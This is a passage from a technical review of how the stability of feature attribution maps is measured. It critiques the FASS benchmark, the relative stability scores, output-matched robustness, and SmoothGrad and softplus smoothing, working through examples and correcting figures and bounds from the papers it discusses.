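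Filtering can also make a method look less stable. Quantus' *Tutorial Handle Changes In Predictions* scores Integrated Gradients maps for 32 photographs with and without the filter, using 20 perturbed copies of each. It prints the scores of 20 photographs, eight of which lose their score when the filter is on. Without the filter, those eight had an average sensitivity of 0.0047, compared with 0.0074 for the other 12, so the filter removed photographs whose maps were more stable on average. The difference may come from the size of the maps. Integrated Gradients attributions add up to the difference in output between the image and the baseline, so a low-confidence prediction may have a smaller map, which changes less in absolute terms. Twenty photographs are too few to show how common this is.

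In this version of the filter, a photograph loses its score if any of its copies changes class. If each copy independently had a 95% chance of keeping the class, only 36% of photographs would keep their scores with 20 copies, and almost none would with 200, Quantus's default for max-sensitivity.

### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) built FASS, a benchmark that counts only perturbations that keep the model's prediction. They argue that most earlier benchmarks do not separate fragile explanations from sensitive models.

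FASS perturbs each image in five fixed ways. It rotates the image by 15 degrees, shifts it sideways by 20 pixels, multiplies its brightness by 1.5, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), or compresses it as a JPEG at quality 40. The network then classifies the original and the perturbed image, and FASS drops the pair if the top class differs.

For the remaining pairs, FASS computes maps with Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and GradientSHAP, a gradient-based way of estimating Shapley values. It compares each pair's two maps by structural similarity, Spearman correlation and the Jaccard index of the 100 highest scores. The composite score is the average of these three measures, with the correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

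Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar tested four networks: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny, and the transformer ViT-B/16. They used 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, 10,000 from CIFAR-10 and up to 30,000 from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects in each. The table shows their averages for ImageNet.

| Attribution method | Structural similarity | Spearman | Jaccard, top 100 | Composite |
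|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The methods ranked in the same order on the other two datasets. A Jaccard index of 0.06 means that only about 11 of the 100 highest scores stayed in the top 100. This test is very strict, because 100 scores are 0.07% of the map.

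Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that stability depends mainly on the attribution method. They report an average gap of 0.21 between the composite scores of Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, and a difference of at most 0.09 between networks for any one method. However, several of the figures conflict and are worth checking before accepting this conclusion.

### Scores that do not add up

Each composite in the table is the plain average of the other three columns, although by definition the correlation should be rescaled before averaging. If the Spearman column already contains rescaled values, the 0.60 for Integrated Gradients corresponds to a correlation of only 0.21 and LIME's 0.58 to 0.16, which would mean the order of the features changed almost completely. If the column contains ordinary correlations, the composites are wrong. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar read the column as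 ordinary correlations and say that Integrated Gradients largely preserves the order of importance, which may be the opposite of what they measured.

LIME's Jaccard index means little in any case, because LIME gave every pixel in a patch the same score. It divided each image into about 100 patches, averaging about 500 pixels each, or 1,500 entries in a map with three color channels. The "top 100" is therefore an arbitrary selection from entries with equal scores.

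The Grad-CAM average for ImageNet is also impossible. The text of *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (2026) gives scores from 0.790 for ResNet-50 to 0.829 for ConvNeXt-Tiny, but an average of 0.722 over all four networks, which is below the lowest score. The paper's supplementary tables give an average of 0.81. Weighting by the number of surviving pairs doesn't explain the difference, because nearly all the pairs come from rotation and noise, where every Grad-CAM score on ImageNet is above 0.722.

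### Why so few predictions survived

The supplement also lists the retention rate for each network. The table averages these rates over the four networks.

| Dataset | Rotation | Noise | Translation, brightness and JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 55% | 71% | Below 0.1% for every network |
| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 20% | Below 0.1%, except for ResNet-50 (up to 9.0%) |
| COCO | 58% | 76% | Below 0.1%, except for JPEG on ResNet-50 (11.7%) and ViT-B/16 (0.3%) |

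Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report an average retention of 63.3% for ImageNet, but this figure covers only rotation and noise. The average over all five perturbations is about 25%. Their averages for the other datasets, 11.5% for CIFAR-10 and 28.9% for COCO, include all five. On rotation and noise alone, COCO's average is 67%, so ImageNet's predictions are not the most robust, contrary to their claim.

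Retention is low partly because the networks weren't fine-tuned for the data. For CIFAR-10, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar enlarged the images from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 and kept the original output layer for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For COCO, they replaced the output layer with a new one for 80 classes but don't describe training it, so its weights were probably random. The high retention on COCO therefore doesn't show that the predictions were good, since a network that gave every image the same label would retain 100%.

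But missing fine-tuning cannot explain the rates below 0.1%, because they also occur on ImageNet, the dataset these networks were trained on. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that the black strip left by translation confuses the networks. A shift of 20 pixels blanks about 9% of an image 224 pixels wide, but more than half of the ImageNet predictions survived a rotation of 15 degrees, which blanks about 10%. An error in the experiment seems more likely. The smallest group of surviving pairs reportedly contained 553, yet 0.1% of 40,000 photographs is only 40. The claim that up to 99% of pairs change their prediction without the filter is therefore not reliable evidence about ordinary image networks.

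Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar repeat the same tables and conflicting figures in the later workshop version.

### Method against architecture

The gap of 0.21 between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients can be reproduced from the supplementary tables only by giving the nearly empty conditions as much weight as the others. With rotation and noise alone, the gap is 0.19. The figure of 0.09 for the largest difference between networks is wrong. On CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM's average composite ranges from 0.55 on ResNet-50 to 0.72 on ConvNeXt-Tiny. That difference of 0.16 is larger than the gap of 0.13 between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients on the same dataset.

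The claim holds up better on ImageNet, where the gap between these two methods is 0.28 and no method differs by more than 0.06 between networks. But this is mostly because of Grad-CAM. Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP differ from each other by at most 0.05 in the published averages, so choosing between them matters no more than choosing the network. Grad-CAM also has an advantage that has little to do with accuracy. Its maps start as a 7-by-7 grid, which FASS enlarges to the size of the image, so they cannot show fine changes in the network's computation.

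The four networks were also trained too similarly to test whether stability is a property of the attribution method. Their architectures differ, but all had ordinary ImageNet training and none was adversarially trained. Experiments that kept the architecture and changed the training found clear differences in map stability. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge that a better-fitted model would probably have more stable maps, and leave separating this effect from the method's to future work.

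### Maps that follow the object

FASS compares the map of the rotated image directly with the map of the original. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar describe no step that realigns the maps, though they note that rotation and translation break the alignment. If a network recognizes a dog by its head and the head moves, a faithful map has to move with it. A 15-degree rotation moves a pixel that is 80 pixels from the center by about 21 pixels, enough to reduce the top-100 overlap of even a perfectly faithful map to zero.

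Grad-CAM is less affected by this because each cell of its grid is 32 pixels wide, so a shift of 21 pixels is less than one cell. A fairer test would rotate the original map by the same angle, compare $\Phi(\tau(x))$ with $\tau(\Phi(x))$, and leave out the blank corners.

Without realignment, FASS cannot support its conclusions that geometric changes destabilize maps more than noise does and that noise-based benchmarks overestimate stability. The first is also inconsistent with some of its results, since Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 scored lower under noise than under rotation for three of the four networks.

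The noise results on ImageNet are the most usable part of the benchmark because noise requires no realignment, the networks suit the data, and each network kept at least 70% of its predictions. Composite scores were 0.82 to 0.92 for Grad-CAM, 0.61 to 0.77 for Integrated Gradients, 0.57 to 0.63 for GradientSHAP and 0.47 to 0.57 for LIME. The filter does not depend on the attribution method, so all four methods were scored on the same pairs within each network. The ranking is therefore credible for this noise level and composite score, but the doubt about the rescaling makes the exact values hard to interpret.

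### What the same label can hide

Even a correct filter removes only the most obvious changes in the model's behavior. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, give an example in which the probability of the correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The predicted label stays the same, but a system that requires a probability of at least 0.8 would now reject the prediction. The filter also keeps pairs in which the network makes the same mistake twice, so a high retention rate does not mean the predictions are right.

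A perturbation that keeps the prediction can change the network's internal computation even more than its confidence. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small network to separate two classes of points, then perturbed some of the points without changing their predicted class. The network's internal representations of some perturbed points were far from those of the original points and close to those of points in the other class.

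A stricter filter also limits the change in confidence. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar mention this option but do not use it because it requires a threshold. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* allows the predicted probability of a network attack to change by at most 0.05. This limit permits larger changes in log-odds near a probability of 1 than near 0.5. In a two-class model, a rise from 0.95 to 0.999 passes the filter, although the log-odds increase from 2.9 to 6.9.

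This may partly explain why the median relative change in that study's scores was 0.04 for both the decision tree and the random forest but 0.11 for XGBoost, another method based on decision trees. The Shapley values for the first two models add up to a probability, so the filter limits the change in their total to 0.05. For XGBoost, they add up to log-odds, which can change far more, so the filter is looser.

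### A different sample for each model

Filtering on the predicted class tends to remove the images that the model was least sure about. Wei and colleagues tested 44 classifiers on photographs of images shown on a screen or in print. Among images that a classifier had originally got right, the 20% with the lowest confidence accounted for an average of 58% of the errors on the mildest screen photographs and 36% on the mildest prints. The filtered score therefore describes the easier cases, although users may most need explanations for the harder ones.

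This selection matters more when a tester compares models, because the inputs that keep their prediction differ from model to model. After rotation, ConvNeXt-Tiny kept its prediction on 68.3% of the ImageNet photographs and ViT-B/16 on 35.7%, so the two sets could share as little as 4% of all the photographs. Their Grad-CAM scores of 0.78 and 0.76 may therefore come from largely different photographs.

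The filter can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose half of the images are easy and half are hard, and both models have a top-k overlap of 0.9 on the easy ones. On the hard images, the robust model has an overlap of 0.5 and the fragile model 0.4. The robust model keeps all its predictions and scores 0.7 on average. The fragile model changes its prediction on every hard image, so the filter removes them all and leaves it with a score of 0.9. The fragile model then looks more stable, although its maps are only as stable as the robust model's on the easy images and less stable on the hard ones.

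Reporting retention rates of 100% and 50% would warn a reader about this example, but it would not show which model is more stable. To find out, the tester has to compare the models on the inputs where all of them kept their prediction. Both would then score 0.9 in the example. This removes the fragile model's false advantage, but it also hides the robust model's real advantage on the hard images. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* doesn't allow even this comparison. It reports 480 accepted perturbations for the decision tree, 471 for the random forest and 463 for XGBoost, but it accepted at most five of the ten candidates for each record, so these counts do not show how many candidates failed the filter.

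## Scores that measure map change against change in the model

Keeping only perturbations that preserve the predicted class still admits some that change the model's computation, as in the toy network of Agarwal and colleagues. They argue that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does, so they divide the change in the map by the change in that behaviour. Kiourti and colleagues compare maps only between inputs that give the predicted class a similar logit. Both approaches try to remove the instability that comes from the model without retraining it.

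### Three relative scores

Agarwal and colleagues object that the local Lipschitz ratio ignores what happens inside the model and assumes that the model treats similar inputs alike. They also convert the changes to percentages, because attribution methods produce scores on very different scales. Their first score, relative input stability (RIS), is

$$\mathrm{RIS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')}{\Phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{x-x'}{x}\right\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)} .$$

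The inner divisions are feature by feature, $x'$ ranges over perturbed inputs with the same predicted class, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero in the outer fraction. Despite the name, a higher value means a less stable map.

Relative representation stability (RRS) has the same numerator but replaces the input with $z(x)$, the activations of a hidden layer. Relative output stability (ROS) uses the logit and needs no access to the inside of the model:

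$$\mathrm{RRS}:\ \max\left(\left\|\frac{z(x)-z(x')}{z(x)}\right\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right),\qquad \mathrm{ROS}:\ \max\big(|f(x)-f(x')|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big).$$

These are the denominators. The ROS denominator is a plain difference, not a percentage, so ROS values are on a different scale from those of the other two scores.

Suppose a perturbation changes the input by 1% and both the hidden activations and the map by 50%. RIS is 50, which looks like a serious fault in the attribution method, but RRS is 1 because the map changed only as much as the activations did.

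For any one perturbation, the denominator is the same for every attribution method, so if one method's map changes twice as much as another's, its ratio is twice as high whichever denominator the tester uses. Moving from RIS to RRS or ROS can change the ranking of methods only if the maximum falls on a different perturbation or different inputs dominate the average. The choice of denominator matters more when a tester compares two models, and it can mislead, as it did when adversarial training made ROS worse by making the logits change less.

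### How a steep layer inflates the input-based score

Agarwal and colleagues link RIS to RRS through the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the hidden layer, which limits how far the activations can move: $\|z(x)-z(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$. The link is easiest to derive if each relative change is the length of the whole difference divided by the length of the original. Let $r$ be the relative change in the map. Then

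$$\frac{r\,\|x\|}{\|x-x'\|}\;\le\;\frac{L\,r\,\|x\|}{\|z(x)-z(x')\|}\;=\;L\,\frac{\|x\|}{\|z(x)\|}\cdot\frac{r\,\|z(x)\|}{\|z(x)-z(x')\|},$$

and taking the maximum over $x'$ gives

$$\mathrm{RIS}\le L\,\frac{\|x\|}{\|z(x)\|}\,\mathrm{RRS}.$$

If RRS stays the same, a layer ten times as steep allows RIS to be ten times as high. A model whose activations change too much under small input changes can therefore have a poor RIS even if the map changes only in proportion to the activations. A similar argument shows that RRS is at most the product of ROS, the Lipschitz constant of the next layer and the length of $z(x)$.

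The change in the map, $r$, appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels. The bound would therefore hold even for maps of random numbers, since it depends only on the fact that a layer's activations cannot change faster than its Lipschitz constant allows. Agarwal and colleagues report that no measured RIS exceeded its bound and that the bounds were on average 233% higher than the measured values, or about 3.3 times as large. These results give information about the layer's Lipschitz constant, but not about the attribution methods.

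The published bound also has two errors. The factor $\|x\|/\|z(x)\|$ appears as its reciprocal, and the proof treats the per-feature percentages in the definitions as whole-vector percentages. The model discussed below, which returns the larger of two inputs, is a counterexample on both counts.

### SmoothGrad first, then close to random

Agarwal and colleagues tested the three scores on German credit records, the COMPAS data on defendants, and the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. For each dataset they trained a logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. They drew 100 test records, perturbed each 50 times with noise of standard deviation 0.05, and scored six attribution methods and a baseline of random attributions. No method was completely stable. On average across the datasets and the model-based scores,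 SmoothGrad did best, outperforming the other methods by 12.7%.

In these tests, the neural network's hidden representation was the first layer's output before its rectified linear units. That output is $Wx+b$, so its change is a fixed linear function of the change in the input. The argument for RRS was that a network can reach the same label by activating different units. A unit that goes from 0.01 to −0.01 at this stage is about to switch off, but it barely affects the length of the whole vector. Measured as a percentage for that unit, the change is 200%, but so is a change from 0.01 to 0.03, which leaves the unit on.

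SmoothGrad lost its lead in a second benchmark from the same group. In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) tested the same six methods on eight tabular datasets, with up to 1,000 test records from each. They redefined the scores with whole-vector norms, based ROS on probabilities instead of logits, and cut the noise to a standard deviation of 0.00001. The table shows RIS on a log scale for logistic regression on two of the datasets.

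| Attribution method | Synthetic data | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 2.49 | 2.33 |
| Gradient times input | 2.50 | 2.41 |
| LIME | 9.10 | 10.64 |
| SHAP | 9.35 | 10.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.69 | 11.39 |
| Random scores | 11.58 | 13.11 |

The three methods with low scores are deterministic, and the three that score close to random maps draw samples. Two random maps differ by about 1.4 times their length however close the inputs are, so dividing that difference by a tiny input change gives a very large ratio. The same happens to any method whose samples differ from one call to the next. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues set a seed for every method, but the pattern suggests that the samples still varied.

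SmoothGrad's stability score on logistic regression is particularly misleading. It was close to that of random numbers, although only the overall size of SmoothGrad's maps can have varied. The gradient of the predicted probability $p$ is $p(1-p)\,w$, where $w$ is the list of the model's coefficients. An average of such gradients is a positive multiple of $w$, so SmoothGrad's noise cannot change the order of the features. The benchmark's own faithfulness test on the synthetic data gave SmoothGrad a perfect rank correlation with the true coefficients.

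For neural networks, some scores were far worse than random. On the synthetic data, SmoothGrad had a log RIS of 31.27 with a standard error of 1.00, against 11.58 for random scores. To do worse than random, a map has to change by many times its original length, which can happen if the original map is almost zero. The standard error also suggests that a single outlying record may have produced the whole result. When one value accounts for nearly all of an average, the standard error equals the average, which makes the standard error 1 on a log scale.

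### Percentages of zero

A percentage change is undefined when the original value is zero, and many maps, including those from Grad-CAM and from LIME for images, contain zeros. The constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ does not solve this, because it prevents division by zero only in the outer fraction.

A pixel's relative change is undefined when its original attribution is zero, so software needs a workaround. *Source code for evaluator.consistency.RIS*, from DIDSR, a research division of the US Food and Drug Administration, replaces a zero divisor with 0.00001. A change in attribution from 0 to 0.001 then counts as 10,000%, while a change from 0.5 to 1 counts as 100%. The pixels that mattered least to the prediction therefore dominate the stability score. The whole-vector norms in *OpenXAI* avoid this problem unless the entire map is close to zero.

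The score depends just as much on the choice of hidden layer. In a tutorial, the Quantus developers computed RRS for Integrated Gradients maps of eight photographs, using the same network each time. The average was about 30 with all layers, 1,682 with three early layers, and 77,205 with one late convolutional layer. The developers had expected the score to depend on this choice, but a reader who saw only one of these averages could not interpret it.

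A single image can also dominate the average of these scores. In the same tutorial, RIS averaged about 869,000 across eight photographs, with a standard deviation 2.83 times as large. That is the highest ratio eight non-negative numbers can have, so one photograph must have produced nearly all of the average. The maps themselves hardly changed, with an average max-sensitivity of 0.00014.

### Matching inputs on the logit

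Kiourti and colleagues change which inputs count as neighbours instead of dividing by the model's change. Their neighbours $\tilde x$ of an input $x$ must satisfy

$$|f(x)-f(\tilde x)|\le\delta\quad\text{and}\quad\|x-\tilde x\|_2\le\rho,$$

where $f$ is the logit of the class predicted for $x$. Output similarity-based robustness (OSR) is the average change in the map over such neighbours:

$$\mathrm{OSR}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\,\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(\tilde x)\|_2 .$$

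Lower values mean more stable maps. Kiourti and colleagues want a score that does not depend on how well the model was trained. In their example, random noise often changed the predicted class, so it doesn't give them suitable neighbours.

They therefore generate neighbours with a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator turns random numbers into images and is trained against a discriminator, which classifies images as real or generated. The "real" images are about 1,500 copies of the image under test, so each image needs its own GAN. The generator's loss has two further terms, which concern the predicted class and its logit. Training takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray, so 1,000 X-rays would take about 50 hours.

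Copying the original exactly would be the best way to fool a discriminator trained only on copies of one image, so any variety among the neighbours must come from the other loss terms and from imperfect training. OSR averages over the images this process produces, and there is no reason to expect them to represent all inputs that meet the definition.

The logit term, as printed, also works against its stated purpose. If $\Delta=f(x)-f(\tilde x)$ is the fall in the logit, the penalty is $\delta-\Delta$ when $\Delta<\delta$ and zero otherwise. An image whose logit is unchanged gets a penalty of $\delta$, and one whose logit has fallen by $\delta$ or more gets none. The generated images in the paper did not all end up near the limit, so either the other terms kept them away from it or the printed formula differs from the code.

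The examples use $\delta=5$. If the other logits stay the same, a fall of 5 in the predicted class's logit divides the odds of that class by about 148, which would lower a probability of 99.9% to 87%. Kiourti and colleagues choose a large $\delta$ to cover a broad range of neighbours, and rely on the class requirement to stop the logit from falling too far. In practice, they also drop the limit on distance, because training on copies is supposed to keep the images close. Without tight limits on the logit or the distance, the test is similar to filtering on the predicted class, but with generated images instead of noise.

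Even a small $\delta$ would not keep the probability constant, because the definition covers only one logit. In a two-class model, logits of 5 and 1 give the first class a probability of 98%. If the second logit rises to 4.5, that probability falls to 62%, although the first logit hasn't changed.

### One ranking for good and bad networks

Kiourti and colleagues tested whether OSR is independent of the model by training two networks on each of three datasets, one properly and the other for only one or two passes through the data.

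| Dataset | Accuracy, well trained | Accuracy, badly trained |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9% | 56.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 94.5% | 76.5% |

Kiourti and colleagues compared OSR with an existing sensitivity score, which measures how far an image's map is from the maps of nearby training images with the same predicted class. The sensitivity score ranked attribution methods differently on the two kinds of network. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients was last for the well-trained network and fourth for the badly trained one. On the X-rays, guided backpropagation went from third to last. OSR ranked the methods in the same order on both networks, and Kiourti and colleagues conclude that it gives a more objective evaluation.

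The experiment varied the length of training, not adversarial robustness. None of the networks had adversarial training, and a badly trained network is not necessarily easier to fool. The study also measured the smallest change to a chosen set of features that causes a misclassification. This change was much smaller for the well-trained networks, so they were easier to fool, at least on those features. A direct test would compare a standard network with an adversarially trained one of the same architecture.

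The two scores differ in the images they compare as well as in their use of the logit. The sensitivity score compares an image with other real images, such as someone else's handwritten 7, whose map ought to be different, while OSR compares it with near-copies. The steadier ranking may come from the near-copies alone. The researchers could have tested this by training the same GANs without the logit term and checking whether the ranking changed.

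Scale is another possible explanation. Kiourti and colleagues describe no rescaling of the maps before they measure Euclidean distances. If one method's maps always have much larger values than another's, that method will rank lower on every network, however steady its maps are. Scale cannot be the whole explanation, because the sensitivity score also depends on it and still changed its ranking. But scale may favour SmoothGrad, because averaging noisy gradients cancels some of their variation and makes the map's values smaller.

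SmoothGrad was the second most robust method by OSR but had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were less robust and had higher fidelity. Kiourti and colleagues ask whether there is a trade-off between robustness and fidelity. Their fidelity score sets random groups of pixels to a baseline and correlates the fall in the logit with the pixels' total attribution. This score suits methods that estimate what a feature adds relative to a baseline, and SmoothGrad does not estimate this.

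A linear model shows the mismatch. For the score $2x_1+x_2$ at the input $(0.1,\,1)$, setting the first feature to zero lowers the output by 0.2, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 1. Gradient times input gives exactly $(0.2,\,1)$. The gradient and SmoothGrad both give $(2,\,1)$. These are the correct slopes, but they rank the features in the wrong order for this test. SmoothGrad may therefore score low on fidelity more because of what the test measures than because its maps are stable.

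### The larger of two inputs

The model $\max(x_1,x_2)$ is a useful check on all these scores because the correct answer is known. Between $(1.00,\,0.99)$ and $(0.99,\,1.00)$, the output stays at 1.00 while the gradient map flips from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. Both maps are exact gradients, so the entire change comes from the model. A score that isolated the attribution method's share of the change should therefore be zero for the gradient.

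RRS requires a hidden layer, such as one with the units $u=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)$ and $v=\max(0,\,x_2)$, whose sum is the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The activations $(u,\,v)$ are $(0.01,\,0.99)$ at the first input and $(0,\,1.00)$ at the second. The gradient flips because $u$ switches off.

The table gives the scores for this pair of inputs. The feature-by-feature percentage is undefined because the gradient map contains a zero, so the relative change in the map is taken over the whole map in every row. The Shapley values have a baseline of zero, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is 0.000001, the default in Quantus.

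| Score | Gradient | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| RIS, whole-vector change | 141 | 2.0 |
| RRS, change relative to the whole layer | 99 | 1.4 |
| RRS, change relative to each unit | 1.4 | 0.02 |
| ROS | 1,400,000 | 20,000 |
| OSR, for this one neighbour | 1.41 | 0.014 |

The gradient gets the worst possible ROS for a map change of this size because the output has not changed, so the denominator is at its minimum, $\epsilon_{\min}$. Without $\epsilon_{\min}$, ROS could be finite for every pair of inputs only if inputs with the same logit always had the same map. Two loan applicants with equal scores would then need the same explanation, even if one qualified through income and the other through savings. ROS also takes a maximum over perturbations, so testing more of them makes it more likely that the score comes from one that hardly changes the logit.

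OSR also attributes the full change to the method. The second input is close to the first and has the same logit, so it counts as a neighbour even when $\delta$ is zero, the strictest possible match on the output.

RRS comes closest to detecting what happened, but its value depends on how the tester normalizes the change in hidden activations. Relative to the whole layer, the activations changed by 1.4%, which makes the map look 99 times as unstable as the model. When each unit is measured separately, $u$ fell by 100%, and the score of 1.4 suggests that the map and the model changed by similar amounts. If the perturbation is reversed, $u$ starts at zero, so its percentage change is undefined. Silent units are common in networks of this kind, so the unit-by-unit version, which is more informative, often can't be computed.

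A developer could also greatly improve the whole-layer score without changing the model's function or any map in the table. If the developer multiplies $u$ by 1,000 and divides its output weight by 1,000, the activations go from $(10,\,0.99)$ to $(0,\,1.00)$, a change of almost 100%, and RRS for the gradient falls from 99 to 1.4.

The same pair of inputs shows the errors in the published bound. The layer's Lipschitz constant is 1.62. With changes measured over whole vectors, the gradient's RIS is 141. The correct factor gives an upper limit of 228, but the printed factor gives 113, which is below the actual score. With percentage changes measured feature by feature throughout, the Shapley values have a RIS of 2.0, but even the corrected factor gives a limit of only 0.07, because the 100% fall in $u$ makes RRS very small. The bound that Agarwal and colleagues prove is therefore valid for the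 scores in *OpenXAI*, once the factor is corrected, but not for their own scores.

This model also gives a reason to doubt that a good score should rank methods in the same order on every network. By OSR, Shapley values are a hundred times more stable than the gradient on this model. For the function $100x_1+x_2$, however, the inputs $(1,\,1)$ and $(0.9999,\,1.01)$ have the same output, and the gradient map does not change between them while the Shapley map moves by 0.014. The order reverses, as it should, because the two functions test the methods in different ways.

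### What equal outputs remove

Matching on outputs works when the output determines the map. In logistic regression, the gradient of the probability is $p(1-p)\,w$, which shrinks from $0.25\,w$ to $0.09\,w$ when $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9. An ordinary distance between maps counts this change as instability. Two inputs with the same $p$ have the same gradient, so any remaining difference between their maps must come from the attribution method. If matching covers all the logits and the limit is tight, it also excludes perturbations that sharply reduce the model's confidence but leave the predicted class unchanged, which a filter on the class would keep.

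If a model gives the same output for two inputs, their Integrated Gradients or Shapley scores have the same total, but that total may be divided differently among the features. Users usually care about this division, and either the model or the attribution method can cause it to change.

In a network with several units, the same output value can occur with many different slopes. The attack by Dombrowski and colleagues kept all the outputs nearly constant but made the maps match those of unrelated photographs. The perturbed images would pass a strict version of OSR's test, and the whole change in their maps would count against the attribution method in the score.

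A tester could remove the model's share of the map change completely only by matching inputs on the quantity the map is meant to measure. For a gradient map, that quantity is the gradient, so an exact gradient method would always score zero. For sampled Shapley values, it is the exact Shapley values, and any remaining difference would be estimation error. Where the tester can compute the quantity, comparing the map with it directly is simpler and measures the error at each input. For LIME on a large network, there is no agreed exact quantity, so the tester cannot match inputs this way.

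## Smoothing the map, and what stability guarantees require

A developer who cannot change a model can still get steadier maps by computing them differently, usually by averaging the map over inputs close to the one being explained. Unlike adversarial training, this does not reduce accuracy, because the original model still makes the predictions. Some smoothing methods also come with a proof that the map cannot change by more than a stated amount.

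### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed in 2017, adds Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature and averages the gradient over the noisy copies:

$$\Phi_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\nabla f(x+\epsilon)\big].$$

SmoothGrad usually averages gradients over about 50 noisy copies of the input, with $\sigma$ set to about 10% of the range of pixel values. Since averaging before or after taking the gradient gives the same result, the exact SmoothGrad map is the gradient map of a blurred model, $f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[f(x+\epsilon)]$.

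In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) prove that the SmoothGrad map is also the list of coefficients of the linear model that best fits $f$ over the noisy copies. LIME would compute the same coefficients if it used Gaussian noise and left out its bins, distance weights and limit on the number of features.

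For the function that returns the larger of two inputs, the SmoothGrad score of a feature is the probability that it is the larger one after noise is added. With $\sigma=0.1$, the map is $(0.528,\,0.472)$ at $(1.00,\,0.99)$ and $(0.472,\,0.528)$ at $(0.99,\,1.00)$. Between these inputs, the map changes 5.6 times as much as the input, compared with 100 times for the plain gradient.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues also give a limit on this ratio for any model. If the model's gradient is never longer than $G$, they state that the SmoothGrad map has a Lipschitz constant of at most

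$$\frac{G}{2\sigma}.$$

This constant is too small, because with $G=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$ it gives 5, which is less than the 5.6 above. A direct calculation gives $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,G/\sigma$, or about $0.8\,G/\sigma$, and the function $|x|$ reaches this limit at zero. The scaling is still right, so doubling the noise halves the limit, regardless of the number of features.

The limit also still depends on the model's steepest gradient, so smoothing reduces the model's share of the instability without removing it. The limit is informative only over short distances, because two gradients no longer than $G$ differ by at most $2G$, and the corrected limit reaches that value at a distance of $2.5\sigma$. With $\sigma=0.1$, this distance is 0.25. Spread evenly over the 150,528 color values of a photograph, that is a change of 0.0006 per value, about a sixth of one step on the usual 256-step brightness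 scale. The attacks that Ghorbani and colleagues ran on photographs are far outside this range.

The limit applies only to the exact average. In a network of rectified linear units, an average over 50 fixed noise samples still jumps whenever one of the 50 noisy copies crosses a border between the network's linear pieces. Each jump is a fiftieth of the size it would be without averaging, which lowers max-sensitivity, but the local Lipschitz ratio has no upper limit. If the software draws new noise for each map, sampling error adds more variation. In their experiments, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues needed fewer copies than their theory requires, and fewer for SmoothGrad than for the LIME variant.

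### Smoothing the network instead of the input

Dombrowski and colleagues smooth the network itself, but only while computing the map. They replace each rectified linear unit with a softplus of sharpness $\beta$ and find that a $\beta$ of about 1 works well. The replacement limits the network's curvature, and so how fast the gradient map can change as the input changes.

For a network with a single unit, they prove that this is the same as SmoothGrad with a particular kind of noise. The gradient of $g(x)=\max(0,\,w^\top x)$ is $w$ when the unit is on and zero when it is off. Averaging over noisy copies therefore gives $w$ times the probability that the unit is on, and this probability rises along an S-shaped curve as $w^\top x$ increases. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, the curve is exactly the derivative of a softplus:

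$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\nabla g(x-\epsilon)\big]=\nabla g_{\beta/\|w\|}(x).$$

Here $\beta$ sets the width of the noise, and $g_{\beta/\|w\|}$ is the unit with a softplus of sharpness $\beta/\|w\|$. The logistic distribution is close to a normal distribution with standard deviation about $1.7/\beta$, so softplus smoothing with sharpness 10 gave $(0.525,\,0.475)$ for the larger of two inputs, almost the same as SmoothGrad with $\sigma=0.1$.

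With more than one unit, the match is only approximate. For a unit with weights $w$, a softplus of sharpness $b$ corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about $1.7/(b\|w\|)$. The same sharpness therefore smooths units with small weights more than units with large ones, whereas SmoothGrad uses the same noise for all units. At a sharpness of 1, a unit whose weights have length 1 is smoothed as if by noise with a standard deviation of 1.7, which is larger than the whole range of a pixel scaled from 0 to 1. Softplus smoothing can therefore describe a much larger neighbourhood than its user realizes. Dombrowski and colleagues state that the theorem holds only for one layer, and report that the two methods give visually similar maps in deeper networks.

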